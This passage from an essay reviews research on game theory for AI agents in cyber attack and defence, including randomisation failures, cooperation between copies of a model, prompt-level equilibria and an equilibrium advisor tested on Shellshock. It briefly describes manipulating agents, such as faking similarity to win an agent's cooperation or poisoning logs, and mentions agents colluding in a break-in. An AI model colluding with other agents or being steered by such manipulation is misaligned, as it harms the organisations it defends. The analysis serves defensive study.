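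A tool that supplies random numbers largely fixed this. With it, the average error for the three commercial models fell from 15–19 percentage points to 2–3, about what chance alone would produce in a sample of that size. But the models did not always use the tool in the game itself, where nobody told them which probabilities to follow. Gemini used it in every decision at k = 2 but in only 38% at k = 8. An informed opponent could still earn roughly 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. For the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, Foster found no statistically clear gain.

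These results support the earlier recommendation to keep a defence policy in a separate program that also makes the random draws. This is more reliable than giving the agent a random-number tool and letting it decide when to randomise.

### Copies that choose alike

Foster points out that an attacker who learns one agent's habits may be able to exploit other agents built on the same model. Shared habits also matter when copies must cooperate. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other player was the same model, then had them play against their copies without communicating. A score of 0 meant doing as well as in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, 1 meant the best possible joint result, and −1 meant the worst.

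Choosing alike helped copies of a model in games where both players gain by matching. In games that reward different choices, several models with downloadable weights, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in these games, so copies can do well even when they need to choose differently. However, Sinishaw and colleagues calculated the scores from probabilities the models stated, and Foster's experiment suggests that a model's actual choices may not follow the probabilities it states.

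If two copies of the company's agent each have to watch one of two machines, the company can assign each copy a different machine. If they choose by tossing fair coins instead, they will leave one machine unwatched half the time.

Similarity between agents also challenges the definition of Nash equilibrium, which has one player change a choice while the others keep theirs. Exact copies of an agent facing the same decision will probably change together. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) proposes an equilibrium in which a player considering a change expects each other player to make the same change with probability b. At b = 0 this is Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 the players act as exact copies.

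Suppose the agents of two companies can each share a threat report, which lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2. In the Nash equilibrium, neither shares. But if both are already sharing, an agent expects to gain 1 and lose 2b by stopping. Sharing is therefore stable under the new definition if b is at least 1/2.

Kundu and colleagues tested nine models in a Prisoner's Dilemma, telling each how similar the other player was. As the stated similarity rose from 0% to 100%, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but stopped cooperating at higher values. Each result comes from only ten samples. In another test, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. An attacker might therefore win an agent's cooperation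 by falsely claiming to be similar to it. Real similarity could also make it easier for agents to collude, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face break-in.

### An equilibrium over prompts

If a model cannot produce every mix of actions, a theory can treat the prompt as the player's choice instead. Zhu (2025), in *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games*, takes this approach. The attacker picks a prompt x from one list and the defender picks a prompt y from another. Each player's model turns the prompt and that player's information into probabilities over actions. The attacker's expected payoff is

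U(x, y) = sum over all actions a and d of P(a given x) × P(d given y) × u(a, d)

where a is the attacker's action, d is the defender's, and u is the attacker's payoff from that pair. The defender's expected payoff has the same form. A pair of prompts is an equilibrium if neither player could do better by switching to another prompt on their own list. Once the expected payoffs are known, this is an ordinary game whose actions are prompts. With finite lists, Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium if players may choose prompts at random.

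Zhu illustrates the idea with rock-paper-scissors in the September 2025 version of *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and each player has five prompts. The table gives the attacker's expected payoff for every pair of prompts, recalculated from Zhu's probabilities. The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's. Brackets show the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors.

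| | y1 (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | y2 (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | y3 (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | y4 (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | y5 (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |
| x2 (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.025 | 0.03 |
| x4 (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| x5 (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |

Zhu gives (x5, y3) as the equilibrium, with a payoff of 0.02 to the attacker, but the payoff is 0. Against y3, rock loses 0.4 on average, paper breaks even and scissors wins 0.4, and x5 plays rock and scissors equally often. The pair is not an equilibrium either, because the defender gains 0.02 by switching to y5. Zhu assumed that tests had found that x5 was the attacker's best prompt on average and y3 was the defender's best reply. Under the listed probabilities, however, x2 is the best prompt on average and y5 is the best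 reply to x5.

The equilibria in which neither player mixes prompts pair x2 with y1, y2, y3 or y4. In (x2, y1), both players choose evenly among the three actions, the usual equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors. In (x2, y3), the defender plays paper 60% of the time, but neither player can gain by switching prompts.

The mistake is therefore in the example, not the definition. The pair (x2, y3) even supports Zhu's point that a limited set of prompts can lead to stable behaviour outside the usual equilibrium. But it is stable only because none of the attacker's prompts makes the model play scissors more often than rock. An attacker who adds the prompt "always play scissors" wins 0.4 per round on average. Real attackers can write new prompts, so an equilibrium over a fixed list offers a defender little protection. The even mix in y1 would still protect the defender against new prompts, if the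 model produced it.

It is not known whether a model would produce it, because Zhu assumed the probabilities instead of measuring them. Foster's results suggest that a prompt asking for an even mix may lead to nearly the same choice every time. Zhu also warns that small changes in wording can greatly change a model's behaviour. Anyone applying the definition would first have to measure the probabilities by running each prompt many times, and then repeat the measurements after every model update. The formula also treats the two players' choices as independent, although Zhu notes that they could be correlated if both players use the same model.

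### Letting software find the equilibrium

A company can also have ordinary software solve the game and give the agent the result. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) do this in *Cybersecurity AI* with a system called Generative Cut-the-Rope. It builds on Cut-the-Rope (Rass, König and Panaousis, 2019), a game in which a hidden attacker moves along a path towards a target while a defender inspects one point at a time.

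The attacker takes a random number of steps between inspections, two on average in these experiments. Suppose the path runs from a laptop through a mail server and a file server to payroll, and the attacker starts at the laptop. Under the Poisson distribution, taking zero, one, two or three steps has weights of 0.135, 0.271, 0.271 and 0.180. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the attacker a 21% chance of reaching payroll before the next inspection and a 32% chance of being at the file server. The defender does not know the path or the starting point, so the solver finds the randomized inspection plan that works best in the worst case.

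The original game needs a map of possible attacks drawn by experts. The generative version automates this in four steps:

1. A language model reads the logs of an AI agent's work and draws a graph of possible attacks.
2. Software scores each route from 0 to 1, with higher scores if the agent needed fewer messages, less text and less money to reach a weakness.
3. A solver finds the equilibrium in under five milliseconds.
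4. The system adds a summary to the agent's instructions and updates it about every 80 tool calls.

In one example, the defender should inspect a point where an attacker could move between machines 67% of the time and a database 33% of the time. As in the two-machine game, the attacker favours the less guarded target, going through the database 67% of the time.

The solver's 3.5% success rate for this attacker was calculated rather than measured. The calculation uses scores for how much work one agent did, which may be a poor guide to another attacker's chances. The graph can also be incomplete. In five exercises, language models found about 70% to 90% of the important points that human experts had marked. If the graph omits a route, the solver will never recommend inspecting that route. An attacker who can write to the logs might try to hide a route or invent one.

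### Whether the advice helped

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the system in 44 attempts to exploit Shellshock, a well-known software flaw from 2014, within 40 minutes. Agents received no summary, a summary assembled by fixed rules, or a summary written by a language model. The intervals in the table are 95% Wilson intervals, calculated from the counts.

| Summary | Successful runs | Success rate | 95% interval |
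|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 15 | 13.3% | 4% to 38% |
| Assembled by rules | 3 of 15 | 20.0% | 7% to 45% |
| Written by a model | 6 of 14 | 42.9% | 21% to 67% |

The rise from 20.0% to 42.9% is a difference between two kinds of summary, both based on an equilibrium, although the paper's abstract presents it as the effect of adding the summary. The estimated difference is 23 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −10 to 51. If the two kinds worked equally well, a difference at least this extreme would occur about 25% of the time (Fisher's exact test). For the model-written summary compared with no summary, this probability is about 11%. An experiment would need about 60 runs with each kind of summary to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 43%.

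Even a clear improvement would not prove that the equilibrium caused it. The rule-based summary also used an equilibrium and did little better than no summary. A model that regularly reviews the logs and suggests what to try next might help without any game theory. The experiment did not test a model-written summary that made no use of an equilibrium, which could settle the question.

The researchers also held matches between teams that each had an attacking agent and a defending agent. They report 25 matches per pairing, but the published percentages are consistent only with totals of 17 to 22. The counts below fit the percentages best and are listed as wins, losses and ties for the team named first.

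| Pairing | Cowsay challenge | Pingpong challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Advice for attacker only v. no advice | 7–9–5 | 4–5–12 |
| Advice for defender only v. no advice | 12–6–3 | 5–3–12 |
| Separate advice for both v. no advice | 9–4–4 | 3–7–12 |
| Shared advice for both v. no advice | 8–7–6 | 11–6–4 |
| Shared advice v. separate advice | 11–3–6 | 9–3–9 |

Teams with shared advice won 19 matches and lost 13 against teams with no advice, a difference that chance could easily produce. The ratio of roughly two to one in the abstract comes from the challenge where teams with shared advice did better. Against teams with separate advice, they won 20 matches and lost 6, which is stronger evidence. If shared and separate advice were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about 1% of the time, ignoring ties. But the agents with shared advice shared all their context as well as the graph, so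 better communication may explain the result.

Advising only the attacker did not help. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest that attackers kept pursuing a recommended path after it had stopped working. An equilibrium computed from an old graph can be worse than no advice if the agent trusts it too much.

Seven of the nine authors work for Alias Robotics, which develops both the agent software and the model in these tests. They therefore have an interest in the result, which makes an independent replication more valuable. Equilibrium advice plausibly helps agents, but these experiments do not establish that it does.

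### Predicting real attackers

Even if the advice helps, equilibrium may be a poor guide to what real attackers do. The matches used the same model on both sides, in two challenges that the researchers rated "very easy". The researchers left tests against the best human teams for later. A direct test would record the predicted probability of each route before intrusions occur and compare these predictions with the routes intruders take.

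In Foster's game, both people and language models went for their own largest prize, which gives some reason to expect that the theory will describe inexperienced attackers poorly. It may describe practiced attackers better, since Foster cites studies in which professional tennis players and penalty takers, who face the same kind of choice repeatedly for high stakes, come closer to equilibrium.

A wrong prediction about the attacker can put the company in danger or make it miss an opportunity. In the zero-sum two-machine game, an attacker in equilibrium strikes payroll only two times in seven. Suppose an attacking agent instead strikes payroll 95% of the time because it is the larger prize. If the company still watches payroll 5/7 of the time, it loses 2.86 on average, as it would in equilibrium, so it gains nothing from the attacker's mistake. Always watching payroll would cut the average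 loss to 0.20, but the loss would rise to 4 if the attacker noticed and switched to the test server.
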